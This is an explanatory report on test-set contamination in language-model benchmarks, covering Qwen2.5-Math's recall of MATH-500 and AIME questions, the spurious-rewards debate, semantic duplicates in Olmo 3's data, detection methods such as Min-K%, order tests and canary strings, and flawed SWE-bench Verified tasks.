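| MATH-500 | 500 | 65.8% | 17.8% | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 56.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 2.9% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0% |

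AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math in September 2024, when the 2024 questions were already public and the 2025 questions were not. Given 60% of each question, Qwen completed six from 2024 and none from 2025. The 2025 questions might have been harder to predict, and a comparison with Llama at 60% can't rule this out, because Llama completed none from either year.

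The results at 80% are more useful. Qwen's completions fell from 17 in 2024 to 5 in 2025, while Llama's fell only from 4 to 3. If the 2025 endings were much less predictable, Llama should have had more trouble too. Qwen's advantage over Llama nearly disappears on questions written after Qwen's release, as it would if Qwen had seen the older questions. LiveMathBench fits the same pattern, with both models at 5% and then at zero.

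Qwen's ordinary scores would not have revealed this. Given the full questions and one attempt at each, it solved four from AIME 2024 and five from AIME 2025. Averaged over 16 attempts per question, its scores were 18.3% for 2024 and 6.9% for 2025, but the two exams may differ in difficulty. Given only 40% of each question, it still answered four correctly for 2024 but none for 2025. The truncated questions are good evidence of exposure, but measuring how much Qwen's MATH-500 score was inflated would require a new set of questions closely matched to that test.

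Qwen completed hardly more of Minerva Math than Llama did, even though the benchmark is public and dates from 2022. An old, public benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee exposure that a probe can detect. AIME 2025 can't serve as a control for models trained after it came out.

The probes need only a model's outputs, unlike detectors that use token probabilities, but they work much better on base models than on chat models. Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen3, the next generation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the questions exactly, but the chat-trained Qwen3-14B completed only 7.4%. Chat training teaches a model to respond to a prompt rather than continue it, and presumably doesn't erase the questions from the model's memory. Adding the chat template, the standard markers that developers put around a user's message, also lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's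 answer accuracy on the truncated questions from 53.6% to 20.2%. An auditor who can reach a commercial model only through its chat interface therefore can't take a low completion rate as proof that the model never trained on the test.

### RandomCalculation: problems that nobody had published

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for the gains from random rewards. Either the training was bringing out memorized answers, or Qwen was so good at mathematics that even noisy training helped it. If mathematical ability was the reason, they argued, random rewards should also help on problems that Qwen couldn't have memorized.

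They wrote a program, RandomCalculation, to generate such problems. It takes whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and joins them at random by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It produced 20 sets of 1,000 expressions, one set for each length from one to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems from the five-step set and, separately, on 700 from the ten-step set, and tested it on the remaining 300 of each.

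The answers often have many decimal places (one is 8586.00036544592), so a reward for exact matches would almost never be paid. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit instead. If the model's answer is $a$ and the right answer is $b$, the reward is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For example, if the right answer is 100 and the model gives 100.4, it loses 0.2 for the absolute error and 0.002 for the relative error, and receives 0.798.

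With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and overtook the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the small gains on five-step problems faded on ten-step ones. Inverted rewards, which were higher for worse answers, quickly ruined its performance. Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination was the main reason for the gains on MATH-500.

This result counts against the idea that Qwen's strength alone makes any reward work. But it doesn't establish contamination as the explanation, because long decimal arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in many ways besides being new. The arithmetic problems need no algebra or geometry, the training set was small, and the reward worked differently. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help with arithmetic, whether or not Qwen had memorized any answers.

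The two AIME exams allow a closer comparison. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, the various substitutes for correct rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This fits the contamination explanation, although 4.5 points on a 30-question test is little more than one question.

### What else could produce the gains

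Part of the 21.4 points may not be an improvement. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the chat template and 72.2% without it. Shao and colleagues started from 49.4%, so training with random rewards brought the model to about 70.8%, close to its original score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had reported starting scores well below the official or standardized figures. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when tested properly.

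The template could also explain some of the difference between Qwen and Llama. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct scored 38.8% with its template and 43.6% without, so it had only about 5 points to recover, compared with Qwen's 22. But this doesn't explain why training with random rewards would teach a model the format.

Shao and colleagues suggest that the effect of random rewards comes from a detail of the training method. The method compares several attempts at the same problem, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If the rewards are random, these changes should cancel out over time. But a clipping rule stops each training step from moving a token's probability much more than 20% up or down. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the rule never limits increases.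 Its lower limit is 0.68, so the rule does limit decreases. Over many steps, the token becomes more likely even though the rewards are random. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the effect largely disappears. On this account, random rewards raise the probability of whatever the model was already very likely to write.

Wu and colleagues think that is the memorized answers, while Shao and colleagues think it includes a habit of writing Python code to work through a problem, even though the model can't run the code. Before the training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained such code. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to over 90%. Making the model begin its response with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points without any training. Shao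 and colleagues also report that the model kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in benchmark questions, which it could not do by reciting old answers. But their experiments don't rule out recall. Rewarding wrong answers raised the MATH-500 score just as much when they withheld the reward from any response that used Python, so code can't be the whole explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards several times, with and without the clipping rule. The score often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. The rule affected at most 0.2% of tokens, which they calculate is too few to guide the training. They argue that random rewards help models that are already strong on the problems, because most of their randomly rewarded attempts are correct. They also report gains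 in a distilled Llama model, one trained on the outputs of a stronger model, but no similar gains in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They conclude from this that contamination doesn't account for the gains.

That conclusion goes too far. They report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the Llama model they started from and the model that taught it, so the distilled Llama is not a clean comparison. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did improve, though more slowly.

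### A memory mechanism, and gains without a leak

The most detailed evidence for recall comes from the model's internals. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training on uninformative or wrong rewards. They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. During training on wrong rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500's answers fell, but the perplexity of the questions and answers together rose. The model became more certain of the answers and worse at predicting the text around them. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

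Yan and colleagues then copied internal activity from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, to see where this restored the correct answers. The copying worked well up to layer 20, but its success dropped sharply at layer 21. They propose that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a memorized answer and that later layers adapt to it. They could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated questions by scaling particular neurons in this circuit up or down.

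The intervention is good evidence that these neurons contribute to the gains. Calling the process memory retrieval also requires that the questions studied were in fact leaked. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards, but learning to format answers or to use Python more often could have the same effect. They attribute small gains on LiveMathBench to formatting. They chose Minerva Math as one of their two main benchmarks because scores on it and on MATH-500 shifted the most. Yet Wu and colleagues found almost no sign that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could recite Minerva Math, so a large shift there is hard to explain by leaked questions.

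*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from random rewards where a leak was unlikely. The experiments used newly generated arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K and versions of OLMo-2, an open model, that its developers had published from many stages of its training. One version started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average over eight runs with random rewards. Four of the eight runs produced most of that gain, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. Results also varied widely across twelve versions from the same phase of training. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that same gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10.

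In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, no run got above 23%. Neither case gave the model a question to recognize, so the instruction must have been bringing out an ability it already had. They conclude that leakage can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, but accept that a large training corpus might contain the generated problems.

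Qwen's MATH-500 gains may still come partly from recall. But random-reward training is a poor test for contamination, because a model can improve without a leak and the result varies from run to run. In the revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards* (February 2026), Shao and colleagues now warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in capability. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, considers the cause of the gains an open question, partly because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

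### What the Qwen team reported

The finding that Qwen2.5-Math had seen many of the MATH-500 questions doesn't depend on this dispute, but it doesn't show how the questions got into the training data. Wu and colleagues suggest they came from ordinary web pages and code repositories that contain benchmark problems with their solutions, and note that such material is very hard to remove from a large collection. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a mathematics corpus of over a trillion tokens, drawn from web text, books, code, exam questions and problems written by earlier Qwen models.

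Qwen says in its release announcement that it filtered this corpus against benchmarks including GSM8K and MATH, the source of MATH-500, to keep test questions out. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes the previous generation's filter, on which the team based this one. That earlier filter strips out punctuation and symbols, then finds the longest sequence of tokens that a training text and a test question share in the same order, allowing gaps. It removes the training text if that sequence has at least 13 tokens and is at least 60% as long as the shorter of the two texts. If a test question has 50 tokens and the training text is longer, the threshold is 30 tokens. The filter would remove a text that shares 40 tokens in order but keep a reworded copy of the question that shares only 25.

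If a text must meet both conditions to be removed, adding the 60% condition can only let more contaminated texts through, yet the announcement presents it as a way to miss fewer of them.

This rule should catch most verbatim copies, and reworded copies don't explain how Qwen could recite questions exactly. Some of the exposure came before the specialist training. The mathematics models started from the general Qwen2.5 models, and Qwen2.5-7B already completed 21.2% of the MATH-500 questions when given the first 60% of their text. The specialist corpus probably added more, perhaps through its synthetic problems. To produce these, the team had an earlier model extract and refine existing questions and answers and write new ones, and that model could have reproduced test questions it had memorized.

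The release announcement also says that the team found and removed many problems in MATH's own training set that closely resembled test questions, so the developers knew that leakage was a risk. For Qwen2, they compared scores on the full tests with scores on only the questions that shared no run of 13 tokens with the training data. The scores were consistent, and the developers concluded that contamination had no significant effect. All of these statements predate the tests by Wu and colleagues, so none of them is a response to those tests.

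A published description of a filter that failed is roughly what one would expect after an accidental leak, but it is weak evidence of innocence, because a company that deliberately trained on the test could publish the same description. There is also no positive evidence of intent, and Wu and colleagues don't allege any. Two Alibaba researchers co-wrote *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, which presents evidence that the company's model memorized test answers, but the paper is not a statement by the Qwen team.

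## Olmo 3 and other training runs whose test exposure is known

Outsiders can't check how the MATH-500 questions got into Qwen2.5's training data, because Alibaba hasn't released that data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the training data of its Olmo models, so anyone can search it for test questions. Other researchers plant a known number of copies of a test in the training data of small models. Researchers can use either kind of model to measure how much a score rises from exposure to a test and how often detection methods find that exposure.

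### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, which the institute released in late 2025. They checked a random 1% of the pretraining text and all the data from the later training stages for semantic duplicates, which are training items that would teach a model to solve a test item even though the wording is different. For example, one task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that turns a nested list into a single flat list. Olmo 3's training text contains a function that does this with different variable names and a different method.

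The team used an embedding model to convert every test problem and every chunk of training text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar numbers. For each problem, the team took the 100 closest matches in each of five training datasets and used a Gemini model to check whether each match was a duplicate. A stronger Gemini model then rechecked the pairs flagged as duplicates. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of 468 problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site.

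Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they searched so little of the pretraining text and because the judge missed some real duplicates. It missed 30% of the duplicates in which the training problem was a broader version of a CodeForces problem. But the judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. A problem counts as matched if any one of its 500 candidates passes, so even a low error rate could inflate the 76% figure. The second check reduces that risk because it uses only the single closest match. That match was a duplicate for 28% of the CodeForces problems, which is a safer minimum.

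The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds, because flattening a list is a standard exercise that any large collection of Python code will contain many times. A model that learned it from ordinary code has learned some programming, which is what MBPP is supposed to measure.

The search also found verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's 1,000 logic puzzles in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The Olmo team reports a ZebraLogic score and filters its training data for benchmark questions, so this was a mistake, and the team has since fixed it. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues think the leaked puzzles probably caused the increase, but they didn't retrain the model without those puzzles, and reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning without any leak.

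### Why word-overlap filters miss semantic duplicates

Most developers' filters search for runs of identical text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 searched for 13 consecutive words shared by a training text and a test question, and its check for GPT-4 searched for a shared string of 50 characters. Spiesberger and colleagues ran these and other published filters on the duplicates they had found.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
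|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 50 shared characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3, 13 shared words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3, full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All the filters tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The list-flattening task shows why the filters do so badly. The MBPP version is a one-line instruction followed by code. The training version describes its input and output in a comment, and its code is recursive, while MBPP's solution uses a loop. The two share almost no runs of words. A filter could require a match of only three or four words, but it would then remove a lot of ordinary Python.

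Embeddings find these pairs but are not precise enough to use as a filter on their own. Even among the pairs with the highest similarity, only 60% to 85% were real duplicates.

### What training on duplicates does to a score

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates from three benchmarks. The largest gain was on MuSR, where they used 250 murder mysteries that ask the model to choose between two suspects. For half of the mysteries, they generated new stories with the same solution and essentially the same reasoning. Training on these stories raised the model's accuracy on the original versions of that half from 66.0% to 87.5%. On the other half, which they had not used for training, accuracy rose 22 points to 87.9%.

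Olmo 3 also improved on MuSR mysteries it hadn't trained on, so it must have learned something about MuSR mysteries in general, beyond memorizing answers. Its score on TrueDetective, a different set of mysteries, stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore describe the effect as shallow generalization, meaning that the gain extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to the wider skill. The evidence that the wider skill didn't improve is weak, because Olmo 3 scored only 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would get about 24%, and a test that hard may not show a moderate improvement.

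The training examples also included reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, so some of the 22 points may come from imitating how Claude solves mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues also tested similar texts that were not duplicates, which barely changed the score. But even the most similar texts in Olmo 3's data were not much like MuSR. New mysteries of the same type with different solutions would have been a better comparison.

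On MBPP, the duplicates added 8.7 points on the half used for training and 7.2 on the other half. Verbatim copies added 16.6 points and 2.4 points respectively, a gap that memorization would produce. The duplicates also raised the model's score on HumanEval, another Python benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like improved programming ability than an inflated score. On ZebraLogic, reworded puzzles barely raised the score, and one way of rewriting them lowered it by over 8 points.

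Another experiment used a duplication rate closer to what a model might encounter in practice. Among the 0.1% of training items most similar to an MBPP problem, about 40% were duplicates, or 4 duplicates per problem in every 10,000 items (0.4 × 0.001). The team therefore mixed four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries into a set of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on mysteries with no duplicates in the training data than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that gap came from the clean version getting worse in the second half of training. The duplication rate was also high for this benchmark. Together the duplicates made up 5% of the data, and the rate was based on beginners' Python exercises, whereas the team had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in its search.

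### Copies, model size and other training

Controlled experiments with verbatim copies show more clearly how the effect depends on the number of copies. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models from scratch on web text with questions from seven benchmarks mixed in. Some questions appeared 4 times, some 12 and some 144, while 10,000 were left out. The effect of exposure is the difference between a model's accuracy on the questions in its training data and its accuracy on those left out.

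| Model size (parameters) | Unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

These models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio popularized by the Chinchilla model. Training on four copies of the test data raised the smallest model's accuracy by 6 points and the largest model's by about 16. Larger models can store more, so they gain more accuracy from the same number of copies.

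Training on other data reduces the advantage a model gets from having seen test questions. When the 124-million-parameter model trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of data, it scored 18 points higher on questions it had seen 12 times than on questions it had never seen. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, Bordt and colleagues could no longer detect a difference. In another run, they put all the copies of the test questions near the beginning. After the model had then trained on five times the Chinchilla amount of clean data, it did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions it had never seen.

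They found the same pattern in a larger model, OLMo-7B, by adding four copies of four benchmarks partway through its training. Its scores immediately rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Two of the benchmarks showed no significant effect by then, and the other two were still about 2 points too high.

Developers now train most models on far more data than the Chinchilla amount. Llama 3 70B was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount for its size. A few stray copies of test questions early in such a run may well have no effect on the final score. The ZebraLogic puzzles are a different case because they appeared in the last stage of Olmo 3's training, which left little time for forgetting.

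Bordt and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by finding the correct option slightly more probable than the others. Reciting a full solution is much harder. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text containing up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 problems, with their solutions. Models trained on ten copies or fewer solved almost none of the problems. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. The gains disappeared when the team changed the numbers in the problems or reworded them, as in the paraphrased reruns of GSM8K.

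That result appears to contradict the Olmo 3 experiment, where training on reworded mysteries helped a great deal, but the models started with different abilities. The ones that Schaeffer and colleagues trained were tiny and could not do competition mathematics at all, so they could get a right answer only by reciting it. Olmo 3 could already solve two-thirds of the mysteries and only had to get better at them.

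Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how well their models predicted the text of the MATH solutions. For almost every model, a single copy in the training data lowered the prediction error below what they estimate a clean model could reach with unlimited computing power. That estimate extrapolates a curve a long way, but the single copy clearly left a trace without raising the score. Auditors can therefore find real evidence of exposure in a model whose score is not inflated.

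*The Contamination Paradox* proposes an explanation for why some experiments find large effects and others find negligible ones. How much a model memorizes a test, it argues, depends on the model's size and on the test's share of the training data. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies come to 140 million. That was 2% of the training data for Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model, but it would be about 0.001% of a run of 15 trillion tokens. But a much larger model would memorize more from the same share, so these experiments on small models can't predict the effect on a commercial one.

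### Min-K% and AUROC

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The best-known method for language models is Min-K%, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. It relies on the idea that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a text from the training data contains fewer. The method takes the k% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

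$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{x_i \in L} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $L$ is the set of least probable tokens in the text $x$, and $E$ is the number of tokens in that set. Shi and colleagues found that k = 20 worked best.

Suppose an auditor tests two sentences of ten tokens each. With k = 20, only the two least probable tokens in each sentence count. In sentence A, the model gives them probabilities of 0.20 and 0.25, whose natural logarithms (−1.61 and −1.39) average −1.50. In sentence B, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.05, and their logarithms (−3.91 and −3.00) average −3.45. With a cut-off of −2.5, the auditor would classify A as seen in training and B as unseen. The auditor has to set the cut-off using texts already known to be in or out of the training data.

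A strict cut-off misses some texts that the model trained on, and a lenient one flags some that it didn't. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a cut-off. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if three seen texts score −1.5, −2.0 and −3.0 and three unseen ones score −2.5, −3.5 and −4.0, the seen text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

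Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% on Wikipedia articles, treating those from before 2017 as seen and those about events from 2023 onwards as unseen. The average AUROC over five models was 0.72. Even that may be too high, because the newer articles mention people and events absent from the models' training data, and the models would assign such text low probabilities whether or not the method can detect exposure. They also trained a Llama model on text into which they had inserted benchmark questions. The average AUROC in that test was 0.86, and questions that appeared more often were easier to detect.

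Later results are less encouraging. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) compares detectors on five open models. On the shortest texts, Min-K% scored an average of 62.3, and averaging over all the tokens scored 62.2. Min-K% did worse on paraphrases, at 58.1. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the method tends to flag unseen text made up of common words. It might therefore flag a plainly worded school mathematics problem that the model had never seen.

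### The order test and canary strings

An auditor who wants to accuse a developer of training on a test needs to know how often the detection method gives a false alarm. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) designed a method with a known false-alarm rate, based on the order of the questions in a published benchmark file. If that order is random, a model that never saw the file is no more likely to favor it than any other order, but a model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which.

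The auditor feeds the whole file to the model in its published order and adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens. The auditor then shuffles the questions and repeats the calculation many times. If $m$ is the number of shuffles and $b$ is the number that the model finds more probable than the published order, then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

If none of 999 shuffles scores as high as the published order, p = 1/1,000 = 0.001. For a model that had never seen the file, the published order would be like any other random order, so it would score highest of the 1,000 one time in a thousand. The p-value is the probability of this result if there was no exposure. Reading it as a 0.1% chance that there was no exposure would be the prosecutor's fallacy again.

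Processing a whole file a thousand times is slow, so Oren and colleagues also devised a faster test. It splits the file into about 50 sections, compares each section's published order with the average of its shuffles, and checks whether the published order consistently scores higher.

The researchers checked the order test on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they had trained on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets, most with about 1,000 questions or fewer. The test missed all three sets that appeared once in the training data and detected all seven that appeared ten or more times. In a further experiment with fewer copies per set, it began to detect some sets at two copies and became reasonably reliable at about four.

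Oren and colleagues then tested four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value for a single benchmark file was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, which they consider borderline given how many combinations of model and benchmark they tested. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, the p-value was 0.507, which is no evidence of exposure, although most Mistral models had done slightly worse on GSM1k's fresh questions than on GSM8K. These two results are compatible because GSM8K questions may have reached Mistral's data one at a time, from forums and homework sites, in which case the model could not have learned the order of the file.

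The order test also gives false alarms if the published order isn't random. If a file groups its questions by topic or numbers them, even a model that has never seen the file assigns a higher probability to the original order than to a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues checked for this by running the same files through BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers. They left out 14 of the 57 exams in MMLU because models that could not have seen them seemed to assign the published order a higher probability.

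Auditors can also look for canary strings, unique markers that some benchmark authors put in their files. A typical canary includes a random code of 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible codes, far too many for a model to guess the right one by luck. If the model can't recite the code, an auditor with access to token probabilities can compare the probability of the real code with those of random codes of the same form. As in the order test, if the real code is more probable than all of 999 random codes, p = 0.001.

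Developers can also search their data for the canary string and delete any file that contains it. But someone who copies a question into a blog post will usually leave out the string, and a model can then learn the question without it. A model might also learn the string from a web page about canaries that contains no test questions.

### MathCONTA and natural contamination

Researchers usually test detectors on copies they planted themselves, often just before the test. In a master's thesis at TU Wien, *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks*, Mathis (2025) tested them on naturally occurring contamination. The MathCONTA dataset has 100 mathematics problems. Half come from OpenWebMath, a public collection of web pages that some open models trained on. The other half come from offline documents and competitions held in 2025, after OpenWebMath was made.

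Mathis tried three detectors on these problems: Min-K%, n-gram accuracy and CDD. N-gram accuracy cuts a text off at several points and checks whether the model produces the next few tokens exactly, much like the truncated-question probes that exposed Qwen2.5. CDD asks the model the same question repeatedly and looks for suspiciously similar answers. Mathis tuned each detector on part of the dataset and counted how many of the remaining problems it classified correctly. None reliably distinguished the seen problems from the new ones, and combining them didn't help significantly.

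With only 100 problems, the experiment could have missed a detector that was slightly better than guessing, but it would have been unlikely to miss one as good as the 0.86 that Shi and colleagues reported for planted questions. The results probably differ because the test questions made up different shares of the training. Shi and colleagues tested their model right after it had trained on a small dataset that included the benchmark questions, whereas a web page in OpenWebMath is a minute part of a model's training. Later training can also weaken the traces that detectors look for. *Hubble* (2025) provides open models trained on texts inserted in controlled amounts, so researchers can test a detector at different levels of exposure before relying on it.

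Mathis also found that the model solved somewhat more problems in the half of MathCONTA it had seen than in the half it had not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ordinary exposure on the web may therefore be hard to detect partly because it has little effect on the model.

### What a result says about the developer

How much a result should change an auditor's estimate of exposure depends on how often the detector catches real leaks. Suppose, with invented figures, that the auditor starts at a 50% probability of exposure, and the detector flags 60% of models that trained on a test and 5% of those that didn't. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.05 = 12 and raises the probability to 92%. A negative result has a ratio of 0.40 / 0.95 = 0.42 and lowers it to 30%. If the 60% came from copies of the test planted in training data, and the detector catches only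 10% of real leaks, a positive result raises the probability only to 67% and a negative one lowers it only to 49%.

If the order test gives a clear positive on a randomly ordered file, an auditor can say that the developer's training data almost certainly contained that file. If the developer had announced that it removed the benchmark, the auditor can also say that the removal failed. The result doesn't show that the score is inflated, since a model can retain traces of a test without doing better on it. It also doesn't show that anyone at the company knew. Olmo 3's training data contained about half of ZebraLogic word for word, which would be a strong positive result. But its developers had run a filter and then published the data for anyone to search, which people trying to cheat would be unlikely to do.

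A negative result means only that the test found no sign of the kinds of exposure it can detect. The order test can detect several verbatim copies of the file in its published order, but the developer may still have trained on a single copy, on scattered questions or on semantic duplicates. A company that keeps its training data secret can pass every one of these tests with as many leaked questions as Olmo 3 had. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against assuming that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since they found the duplicates only because its developers were open about the training data.

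## SWE-bench Verified: coding models that recall the published fixes

A careful developer could in principle have kept GSM8K and MATH-500 out of its training data, but keeping out the answers to SWE-bench Verified is nearly impossible because they are part of popular open-source software. The benchmark consists of bugs that programmers fixed years ago, and later versions of the software contain their fixes. A model trained on current code may therefore have learned some of the answers even if its developer deleted every copy of the benchmark.

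### How a bug report becomes a task

Each task is built from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request for one of 12 Python projects, and the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and the ones in the benchmark contain both a solution and new tests. The human solution, called the gold patch, is the reference answer. The agent gets the issue's text and the project's code from just before the fix. The grader then runs the project's tests, which the agent never sees.

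Anyone can download the benchmark from Hugging Face, where each row holds the issue, the gold patch and the tests. The tasks date from 2013 to 2023.

The tests can be unfair because programmers wrote them to check one particular solution. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue describes a function that ignores one of its settings, but the test requires a warning in the exact words that the programmers settled on in the pull request discussion, which the agent can't see. OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, three to a task, and dropped any task in which at least one of them found a serious flaw. That removed 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 in SWE-bench Verified came from the rest. Even then, OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the material.

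### The audit of 138 hard tasks

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only 6 points in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

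In 49 of the 82, the tests accept only one way of implementing the solution. One task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution with a differently named function fails. In another 26, the tests check for features that the issue doesn't describe. A task from the mathematics library SymPy comes from a pull request that fixed three separate problems, but the issue given to the agent describes only one. The last 7 have other flaws.

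The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, since OpenAI chose to audit tasks that o3 had trouble with. But the 82 tasks alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Flawed tests favor models that have memorized the original fix, because these models can supply details that the issue leaves out. The same tests lower the scores of other models.

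### The edit_only parameter

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In the Latent Space podcast interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, OpenAI's Olivia Watkins and Mia Glaese explain that the team then found that the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, contained information the task had not provided. This led to the wider investigation.

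OpenAI's example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django's model formsets let people edit several database records on one page. In the ticket *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, Graham notes that website developers have no reliable way to stop people from adding new records through such a page. Graham asks for an "edit only" view but doesn't name the setting that turns it on. The tests use a parameter named edit_only, so an agent could build the requested view, pick another name, and fail the tests. Rav (2016) proposed the name can_create in a mailing-list post with the same title as the ticket.

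GPT-5.2 chose edit_only. Its chain of thought included that this parameter existed, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and that the code it was working on might predate it. Django added the parameter in version 4.1 (Django, *New FormSet.edit_only only set when formset created by modelformset_factory*, 2022).

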